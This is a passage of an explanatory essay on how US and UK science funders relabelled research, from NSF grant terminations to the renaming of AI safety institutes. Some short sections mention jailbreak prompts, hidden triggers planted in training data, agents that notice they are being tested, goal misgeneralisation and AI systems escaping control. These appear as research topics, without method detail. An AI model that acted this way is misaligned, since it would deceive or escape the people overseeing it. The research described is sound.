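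In April 2025 NSF announced that it would not support work on misinformation that could be used to restrict Americans' speech, or efforts to broaden participation in science that favoured some groups over others. It began terminating grants that day and had ended more than 1,500 by the summer. Education research lost the most.

Many of those grants contained language that NSF had asked for, because Congress had included the participation of women and minorities in its 2010 list of broader-impacts outcomes. In many proposals, these promises probably did little to win the grant. A few years later, the same sentences could get a grant flagged on a list and contribute to the loss of its funding.

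For projects that really were about misinformation or unequal access to science, the terminations were selection in reverse. The funder changed its portfolio by removing people, and their research stopped or continued on other funding. Redirection may follow, because a laboratory that has lost its grant needs another one. A court order has made this easier to study. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California, but the order did not cover researchers elsewhere who had lost similar grants. Whether researchers got their money back therefore depended partly on their employer, which has little to do with how willing they were to change subject. Comparing what the two groups publish over the next few years would show how much of any change in subject came from losing the grant.

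### "Climate change" after 2016

The wording of grants also changed during the first Trump administration. In November 2017 NPR, the American public radio network, counted NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or public summary. The number had dropped by about 40% in a year, while alternatives such as "extreme weather" had become slightly more common.

The drop happened too quickly to be explained by a change in research subjects. NSF usually takes about six months to decide on a proposal, so many of its 2017 grants began as proposals from 2016, some from before the election. The abstract can still change after the award. Funding didn't change much either. Trump proposed cutting NSF's budget by 11% for 2018, but Congress raised it.

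Scientists told NPR that they were choosing their words to avoid attention, and in at least one case an official chose the words for them. In August 2017 an energy department laboratory asked Jennifer Bowen, an ecologist at Northeastern University, to remove "global warming" and "climate change" from the abstract of her proposal to study salt marshes, citing restrictions on language in the president's budget. The laboratory had already accepted the proposal, and the study did not change. This is relabelling, and the old words were also decoration because they affected neither the award nor the work.

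The phrase had been getting rarer for some years before 2017, so Trump's election can't account for the whole fall in NPR's count. NPR's search would also miss abstracts that discussed rising seas or warming oceans without using the phrase, which may be why it found so much change. Still, the timing and the budget both suggest that most of the grants involved were relabelled.

The same conclusion can't be drawn about 2025. In 2017 researchers were guarding against something that mostly didn't happen, and they lost nothing by changing a phrase. In 2025 NSF did end grants, and a person read the flagged ones, so renaming a misinformation study might not have saved it. I expect both responses, with relabelling common among projects that a search flagged by accident and real changes to the research among those it flagged correctly.

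There is little good evidence yet on how much of the change is in wording and how much is in the research itself. Counting flagged words in new abstracts can't separate the two, because the count would fall in either case. NSF also made fewer new awards in 2025, which lowers every count, and applicants can now have a language model remove a list of words in seconds. A more useful analysis would delete the flagged words and their likely substitutes from abstracts written before and after January 2025, then compare what was left. If the methods, data and cited literature were the same, only the wording would have changed.

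### Appointees and Executive Order 14332

On August 7, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. It made political appointees responsible for reviewing both new calls and individual awards. Under the order:

1. Discretionary awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".
2. Peer reviewers may still advise, but appointees have to use their own judgement and may not routinely defer to them.
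3. Agencies have to write terms into grants that let them end an award when it no longer serves their priorities or the national interest.

The argument that mission language steers research depends on fit with the funder's aims affecting who wins awards. That was doubtful for NSF, but it is more plausible now that an appointee can reject proposals the reviewers liked.

However, an appointee who reviews awards under the order has little time for each one. NSF makes roughly 10,000 awards in a normal year, and one person who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks. Agencies can share the task among several appointees, but few of them will be specialists, and most will probably rely on a title and a summary. They may miss a theory of failure presented as drone research, which an expert in computer vision would notice. The order therefore increases the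 reward for relabelling research as well as for doing what the president wants.

In the game that van der Meulen described, a researcher keeps promises because the funder may punish a broken one. Under the order, a researcher who keeps every promise can still lose the grant if priorities change. A five-year grant that starts in the autumn of 2026 will run until 2031, and a new president will take office in January 2029. A prudent applicant will therefore name a public goal that both parties support, such as national security or economic competitiveness. If mission language about security becomes more common in NSF abstracts over the next few years, some of the increase will come from applicants trying to protect their grants against a change in priorities.

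### Whether the money followed the words

Kratsios and Vought called for more foundational research in their memo for fiscal 2028, and Stone repeated the call in a September letter. Unlike the flagged words, "foundational" names no subject, so almost anyone can claim it. Researchers who spent the last decade justifying theoretical work by its usefulness can now present their applied projects as theory.

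It is too early to see the memo's effect on research, but anyone could test its effect on calls for proposals now, because most of NSF's large programmes issue a new version of the same call every year or two. If the twelve calls of August 2026 differ from their earlier versions only in the opening paragraphs, the memo's language probably doesn't affect which projects get funded. New review criteria, or a new split of the money between topics, would suggest that it does.

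Budgets offer an earlier check because they force governments to choose what to fund, which mission language does not. Trump's 2026 budget requested $3.9 billion for NSF, down from about $9 billion in 2025, and the federal count of AI spending lists how much of that request is for AI.

| NSF, $ million | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 890 | 517 | −42% |
| Everything else | about 8,100 | about 3,400 | −58% |
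| AI as a share of the total | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

AI was a priority in that it would have lost less funding than other subjects. A machine-learning group would still have competed for much less money, despite what NSF wrote about technological supremacy. Part of the rise in AI's share could also come from classification, because staff have to decide how much of a project in, say, robotics or statistics counts as AI.

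Trump's 2027 request for NSF again made AI a priority while proposing a deep cut, to roughly $4 billion. To spend as much on AI as in 2025, NSF would have to devote 22% of that budget to AI, more than twice its earlier share. Under the House subcommittee's figure of $7 billion, NSF would have to devote 13%.

Congress decides the total budget, but the administration can choose how to divide it through its calls for proposals and its appointees, so its priorities can matter a great deal. If NSF's budget stays flat and AI's share rises from 10% to 13%, about $270 million a year moves to AI from other fields. Most of it would go to people who already work on AI, which is a selection effect, and some would go to chemists and ecologists who add a neural network to a project they had already planned.

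## Safety research under other names

AI safety research is work meant to stop AI systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or misaligned aims. American and British agencies have funded it for about a decade, but their stated reasons have changed several times. Officials have justified it as explainability for soldiers, trustworthy AI, safety and, since 2025, security and competitiveness. Some topics have kept their funding through every change of label, but others lost it when agencies dropped the label that had justified them.

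### Explanations for soldiers

By 2015 neural networks outperformed older methods at many tasks, but even their designers often couldn't tell why a network had made a particular decision. DARPA planned a programme on explainable AI (XAI), in which a system gives its users reasons for what it does. The agency published a call in August 2016 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021.

DARPA named different beneficiaries of its explainable AI programme to different readers. The 2016 call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described "end users" who had to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same words to "future warfighters". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, which Gunning and Aha wrote for other AI researchers, listed transport, medicine and finance alongside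 defence. David Gunning managed the programme, so he was probably responsible for much of this wording.

The military purpose affected the design. DARPA chose test problems in two areas, classifying events in multimedia data and controlling an autonomous system on simulated missions, because they matched intelligence analysis and military autonomy. This link weakened once the research began, because DARPA let the eleven technical teams work on a wide range of problems instead of testing them on common ones as planned. Some teams made heat maps showing which parts of an image a network had relied on, and others worked on questions about videos or on a robot finding its way indoors. About 12,700 people took part in the teams' experiments. Most were probably not soldiers, since about 10,800 took part unsupervised through services such as Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online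 jobs.

The teams found no single kind of explanation that suited everyone. DARPA had assumed that a more explainable system would be less accurate, but some teams found that training a system to explain itself could also improve its performance. One team was supposed to build a computer model of how people understand explanations, but this proved too hard, and it produced descriptive models instead.

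DARPA's managers believed that its explainable AI (XAI) programme had stimulated research well beyond the teams it funded. They are probably right to some extent, since XAI became a common name for the whole field. But before DARPA called for proposals, researchers had already published several well-known methods, and the agency had spent a year surveying the field. From 2018 the European Union's data protection law also gave companies a reason to explain automated decisions. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the field's growth came from DARPA.

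DARPA's programme aimed to get operators to trust a system as much as it deserved and then to use it. Preventing a catastrophe was not part of the case for the programme. Speculation about an AI apocalypse had been in the news when DARPA planned it, but by 2021 the programme's managers regarded the idea as a distant curiosity.

### Trustworthy AI

Governments of different parties used the broader label "trustworthy." A European Commission expert group published guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. President Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies in December 2020, and the Biden White House listed trustworthy AI first among its research priorities in 2023.

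The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. It describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. Researchers who studied car crashes and researchers who studied discrimination could therefore both describe their work as "trustworthy" AI. This helped both groups while officials liked the word, but it also tied safety to fairness, which became a political liability in 2025.

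### A call that defined safety

NSF put the word "safe" in the title of its February 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES), which offered $20 million over two years for research on systems with machine-learning parts. NSF ran the programme with the foundation Good Ventures and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million towards the planned total and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

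NSF justified the programme by citing the spread of AI into medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines. But its list of behaviours to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry in research on advanced AI. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded according to how little dirt a camera can see might learn to hide the dirt.

Every proposal needed four extra sections, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of them:

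- a description of the system's components, with reasons why they suited it
- a plain-language account of what safety meant for the whole system, "end to end", and why it was critical
- the conditions under which the system would be safe, and a technique for establishing how far it was
- a plan to test the result, which for the larger projects had to include a real system

NSF also ruled out projects that applied existing machine learning without attention to safety, and projects that improved safety only as a by-product of better accuracy. These rules made relabelling much harder. Bateyko and Levy found that agencies rarely turn the goals in a programme description into binding rules. In this case, however, NSF would not consider a proposal unless its research plan included the safety goal.

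Conformal prediction, a statistical method that one of the winning projects names in its title, is a fairly simple way to get a guarantee with a precise error bound. Suppose a self-driving car estimates its distance from pedestrians, and its engineers have recorded 99 past errors. They sort these by size and find that the 95th smallest is 1.2 metres. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. It exceeds the 95th recorded error in only five of those places, so the chance that it is larger than 1.2 metres is at most 5%. The engineers can then rely on that 5% limit if the car's controller always leaves 1.2 metres to spare.

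The calculation fails if conditions change. Errors recorded on clear days don't support any guarantee in fog, so NSF wanted applicants to state their assumptions about the environment.

The computer scientist with the image-recognition project would have struggled with this call. The proposal would have needed to specify a particular system, such as a car's camera, define safe behaviour for it and include a way to check that behaviour, rather than offer only a theory of failure. The version about an enemy fooling a drone would not have qualified, because NSF excluded research on protecting systems against adversaries.

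### The first eleven projects

NSF expected to make nine awards a year but made eleven in the first round, worth $10.9 million in total, an average of just under $1 million each. The projects and universities below come from NSF's announcement and are grouped by subject based on its summaries.

| Subject | What the project is about | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Control and robotics | A supervisor that steps in when a robot or car is about to act unsafely | Princeton |
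| Control and robotics | Power systems under rare or unexpected conditions | Virginia Tech, Berkeley |
| Control and robotics | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State |
| Control and robotics | Reinforcement learning that keeps to a precise specification | Pennsylvania |
| Control and robotics | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes | Illinois, South Carolina |
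| Control and robotics | Linking a system's design to safety monitoring during use | Pennsylvania, Berkeley |
| Verification and testing | Rare but realistic scenarios that make autonomous vehicles fail | Virginia |
| Verification and testing | Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta |
| Generative models | Theoretical assurances for systems like ChatGPT | Harvard |
| Generative models | Checking and enforcing limits on what AI programs generate | UCLA, Illinois |
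| Unfamiliar data | Recognising inputs unlike the normal data | Wisconsin–Madison |

Most of the investigators were already working on subjects like these. According to *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop of SLES grant holders and other researchers, most of the grant holders have roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems (which join software to machinery) and formal methods (which use logic to prove that a system meets its specification).

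Individual researchers had also done related work earlier. Dung Tran at Nebraska and Weiming Xiang at Augusta had helped to build a tool for verifying neural networks. Sharon Li at Wisconsin had published on recognising unfamiliar data since 2017, and Claire Tomlin at Berkeley had studied safe control since the 1990s. The project at Illinois and South Carolina extends Simplex, a design from the 1990s in which a simple, well-tested controller takes over when a complicated one brings the system close to danger.

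The generative-model projects are the most likely cases of redirection. ChatGPT was six months old at the first deadline in May 2023, so nobody had a long record of work on systems like it. But the change was partial. Cho-Jui Hsieh at UCLA and Huan Zhang at Illinois had spent years proving limits on how neural networks, mostly image classifiers, respond to small changes in their inputs, and they now applied related ideas to programs that generate text. As with the drone footage, whether this counts as redirection depends on whether the new material raised new difficulties. It probably did, because a text generator makes a long chain of choices and a classifier makes only one.

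SLES mainly funded researchers who were already doing this kind of work, and its timetable encouraged this. Applicants had three months to write a proposal with a safety plan and a validation plan, which is much easier for someone who already has both. Some of the projects might also have won money from NSF's long-running programme on cyber-physical systems. If so, SLES added less safety research than its budget suggests.

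The resulting projects fit poorly under the heading Open Philanthropy gave its grant. Only two of the eleven study the kind of model that has since become most capable. Methods for proving that a robot is safe could in principle extend to such models, but Alur and colleagues write that strong bounds on the behaviour of large language models are difficult to achieve in practice.

### What the programme left out

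NSF held a second competition in January 2024 and has since archived the call. The organisers of the February 2025 workshop at the University of Pennsylvania thought the SLES investigators covered too little of the subject. They also invited learning theorists, who could offer guarantees at the design stage, and natural language processing researchers, who could work on making large models more factual and logical.

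The participants gave one of their four working groups to attacks and defences, the area NSF had excluded. An attacker can write a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, plant a hidden trigger in its training data, or extract private data from it. The working group thought planted triggers needed more study in robots and in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software. It also wanted research on groups of agents, in which one mistaken agent might persuade the rest, and on models that reason at length before answering.

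NSF's call included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but the topic appears in none of the eleven summaries. The working group saw it as a promising defence but warned that some studies cover only toy examples and that attackers could use its findings to target attacks better.

Another group tried to define safety and found that participants meant three different things by it. Some meant that a system stays within safe states, so that a small drone never hits the ceiling. Others meant that a system withstands adversaries. The rest meant safety for the people who deal with a system, who need to understand what it will do and what its limits are. On this last view, a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons is unsafe. NSF had designed SLES around safe states. The security programmes that followed put far more emphasis on adversaries, and the people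 around a system got less attention than before.

### The consortium's agreement

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, together with a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. NIST's adviser Jacob Taylor said the invitation went to "all organizations interested in AI safety". Members signed a cooperative research agreement. Under American law, an agency can contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but can't pay its partner. NIST therefore couldn't use funding to steer members, but it could decide which topics they would work on together.

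In March 2025 NIST sent members a new version of their agreement. Relying on a report in Wired, Smith (2025) says in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected members to bring. The December 2023 agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs. The new agreement prioritized "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Wired also reported that the new version dropped work on labelling synthetic content, such as faked images.

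The word "bias" remained in use but took on a new meaning. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot treats men and women differently could use nearly the same code, with different questions, to test whether it treats conservatives and liberals differently. This would be a real change in the research and would take very little extra work, but it would leave the original question about men and women unanswered.

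NIST (2026) renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in a notice of May 29, which cites Trump's January 2025 order on American leadership in AI and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The notice keeps much of the 2023 text, in which the consortium was to find "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics" to promote the development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI. The consortium is still to find these techniques and metrics, but now to promote "the development and use of AI". NIST also changed the invitation and now seeks "technically capable organizations".

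In early 2024 the consortium had five working groups, on generative AI risks, synthetic content, capability evaluations, safety and security, and red-teaming (testing that tries to make a system misbehave). It now has six task groups. Three, on draft testing standards, evaluation methods and documentation, continue the general work of measuring AI. Another will help build tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. NIST is restarting the old group on chemical and biological security and has no group on synthetic content.

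The remaining group will work with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on a programme called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL). Its subjects include misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, and it aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST therefore still plans to address bias and misinformation where they might mislead an intelligence analyst.

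NIST also controls how members describe this work. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement allows members only one approved public statement about the consortium, which describes the aim as "innovative and secure" AI. Members must also send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. A count of mission language on members' websites would therefore measure how often they had copied NIST's sentence.

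The list of groups may also make the work look more continuous than it has been. In July 2026, NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, more than two and a half years after the consortium began.

### Two institutes change their names

The British government moved first, in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer work on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). Peter Kyle, who wrote to the Alan Turing Institute five months later, said that the security institute's work would not change.

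Kyle's assurance was close to the truth for the institute's main subjects. The institute still tests, as it has from the start, whether advanced models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Research on social topics did not stop completely either. In late 2025 its researchers and university colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked about politics with chatbots. The techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so the study is hard to distinguish from research on misinformation.

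The government has since widened its idea of security. The Cabinet Office's October statement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), lists "loss of control", in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, among the risks ministers might address through a cyber security bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control.

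The US AI Safety Institute nearly closed before it changed its name. In February 2025 the press reported that the administration would dismiss as many as 500 NIST staff, mostly recent hires, and most of the institute's staff were new. Its defenders used mission language. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the harm to national security would be "immense", and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China".

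The institute survived, but in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* compares this change with the later renaming of the consortium, because officials dropped "safety" from both names. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, asked the centre to test AI for risks in cyber security, biology and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign systems.

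When CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that autumn, it measured how well they resisted attacks and how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government. It reported that they repeated about four times as many of these claims as American models did. So CAISI also studies misinformation when it comes from a rival state.

| Body | New name | Topics that stopped | Topics that continued |
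|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Bias; disinformation as a stated priority | Cyber and biological misuse, loss of control, alignment, some work on persuasion |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Synthetic content | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, tests of advanced models |
| US consortium | NIST AI Consortium, May 2026 | Fairness, synthetic content | Evaluation, documentation, chemical and biological security; misinformation, for intelligence analysis |

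The focus on competitiveness has also led to new work. NIST has set up two AI Economic Security Centers with MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. One centre develops AI agents to make American factories more productive, and the other develops them to protect critical infrastructure from cyber attacks. NIST expects both to protect "U.S. dominance in AI innovation". Factory productivity has little to do with safety under any of the definitions from the Pennsylvania workshop.

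### Alignment as a security problem

The Alignment Project is the clearest sign that Britain kept the core of safety research. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. The AI Security Institute launched the project in July 2025 with about £15 million from public and private funders, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 grants in eight countries and said the fund had grown to £27 million.

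The institute's list of topics, which includes complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and interpretability, would look odd under most definitions of national security. The list is also meant to get mathematicians, economists and psychologists to apply their methods to a problem that few of them have worked on. The results of ARPA-E's energy grants suggest that recruiting outsiders can work, but nobody has yet checked whether the 60 winners are newcomers, which their publication lists would show.

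As the US AI Action Plan required, DARPA started AI Forge, a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, with NSF and CAISI. In June 2026 the partners published DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams that sets out the research problems and the military reasons for solving them. NSF counts 15 research challenges in the three areas. NSF had issued its own call for safety research three years earlier.

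| | SLES call, 2023 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A system that pursues the wrong goal | "Competently achieving unintended objectives" | "Goal misgeneralization" |
| Looking inside a model | Reverse-engineering its internal logic to find unexpected behaviour | Finding the internal causes of decisions so that operators can predict and audit them |
| Systems in use | Monitoring for unsafe behaviour | Monitoring, with automatic correction while the system runs |
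| Attackers | Excluded | One of the three areas |
| Examples of use | Medicine, criminal justice, finance | War and intelligence |

A good part of AI Forge counts as relabelled safety research because the technical problems overlap so much. DARPA now uses more of the vocabulary of alignment than NSF did. One challenge is to build secure containers for agents whose learned goals may diverge from the operator's. Another is to design tests that remain valid when an agent realizes it is being tested. DARPA also plans for the possibility that an "AI scientist" goes rogue, a fear its managers had considered a distant curiosity only five years earlier.

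The new treatment of attackers changes the content of the call. The computer scientist's proposal about an enemy fooling a drone, which NSF would have rejected in 2023, now fits it very well. Other requirements come from military work, such as preventing an agent from mixing up secret and ordinary files.

DARPA wants to influence researchers it does not fund. It argues that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community", and that companies neglect these problems because they offer no immediate profit. Alur and colleagues had made almost the same argument about companies to justify public funding for safety in general, without the military purpose.

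AI Forge's terms favour people who already work on its topics. A team can get $750,000 to $3 million, but for no more than a year, whereas the largest SLES grants ran for up to four. A newcomer can hardly learn a field and produce results in one year. But the programme also gives university teams access to the most advanced models and to computers they could not afford, which might tempt some people to change subject.

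Universities had little part in setting the agenda. DARPA reports that eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. The programme's forum site, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so it is too early to say what the research will look like.

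### The case for the security label

Safety researchers who welcome the new language can point out that both governments still fund research on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and whether it might escape its operators' control. Many safety researchers worry most about these harms, and defence and interior ministries already consider them their responsibility. A government that dislikes regulation and the word "safety" therefore still has reasons to study them.

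Security is also a more stable justification because both parties support it. Support for the terms "trustworthy" and "fair" depended on which party held office, and American work that relied on them lost its place within months of the change of president.

Much of the technical work probably doesn't depend on who pays for it. If an agent learns the wrong goal in training, the cause is the same whether the agent books hotel rooms or plans patrols, and a method that detects the mistake in one agent may well work in the other. As long as researchers can publish, hospitals and airlines could benefit from research funded by the defence department.

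But it is hard to show that the label protected this work. Models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and ministers might have paid for tests of biological and cyber risks whatever they called the institute. When Narayan urged companies to hold back systems they couldn't control, twenty months after the name change, he was responding to what AI agents can now do.

The argument about shared benefits is weakest where results may not be published. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* notes that NIST will decide on requirements for classified or national-security work after the new consortium starts. A classified method for controlling agents would help nobody outside the government, and outside scientists couldn't check it.

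### Harms that a state overlooks

Critics reply that the security label covers only the harms that a state recognises. Smith mainly objects that officials have treated a measurable defect as an ideology. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Compared with its answers to standard American and British English, its answers to the other varieties were 9% worse for comprehension, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension. In another study, women appeared in only 16% of the pictures of financial analysts that image generators produced, though they make up 43.9% of the profession in the United States.

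These failures count as safety failures under the Pennsylvania workshop's definitions, because people who rely on a chatbot to claim a public benefit can be harmed by a misunderstanding. They have no obvious place in a security programme, because they are not attacks and no enemy gains from them. Research on them has lost support as well as being relabelled. NIST has removed fairness from the skills it wants, and NSF ended grants on related subjects in 2025.

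A government's own use of AI can also cause harm, through surveillance or strikes on the wrong target. DARPA defines AI control as building systems that "reliably execute human intent". By that definition, a system that carries out an unlawful order is under control. The definition suits an engineer trying to keep a drone on course, but it leaves out whether the order should have been given, which researchers on AI ethics and law would regard as part of safety.

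Better control may also lead to more military use. DARPA wants records of where each component of a system came from so that the military can deploy AI quickly and with confidence. Gunning's programme had a similar purpose, since soldiers who trust a system are more likely to use it. Whether this makes people safer depends on how the military uses the system, and laboratory tests can't measure that.

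The two sides disagree most about how well safety methods transfer between settings. The methods transfer well for failures inside a model, such as a wrongly learned goal, but badly for failures that depend on who is using it. Alur and colleagues give the example of a robot that spills water, which matters little in a laboratory but much more in the home of someone who needs care. Security programmes will seldom fund research on robots in such homes.

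A researcher on dialects could still apply to work on BENGAL, because an intelligence analyst also needs a model that understands English as people speak it. The proposal could keep the same tests and nearly the same code. But the agency would choose which varieties of English mattered, and it would probably favor those spoken by the people it monitors over those spoken by Americans applying for benefits.
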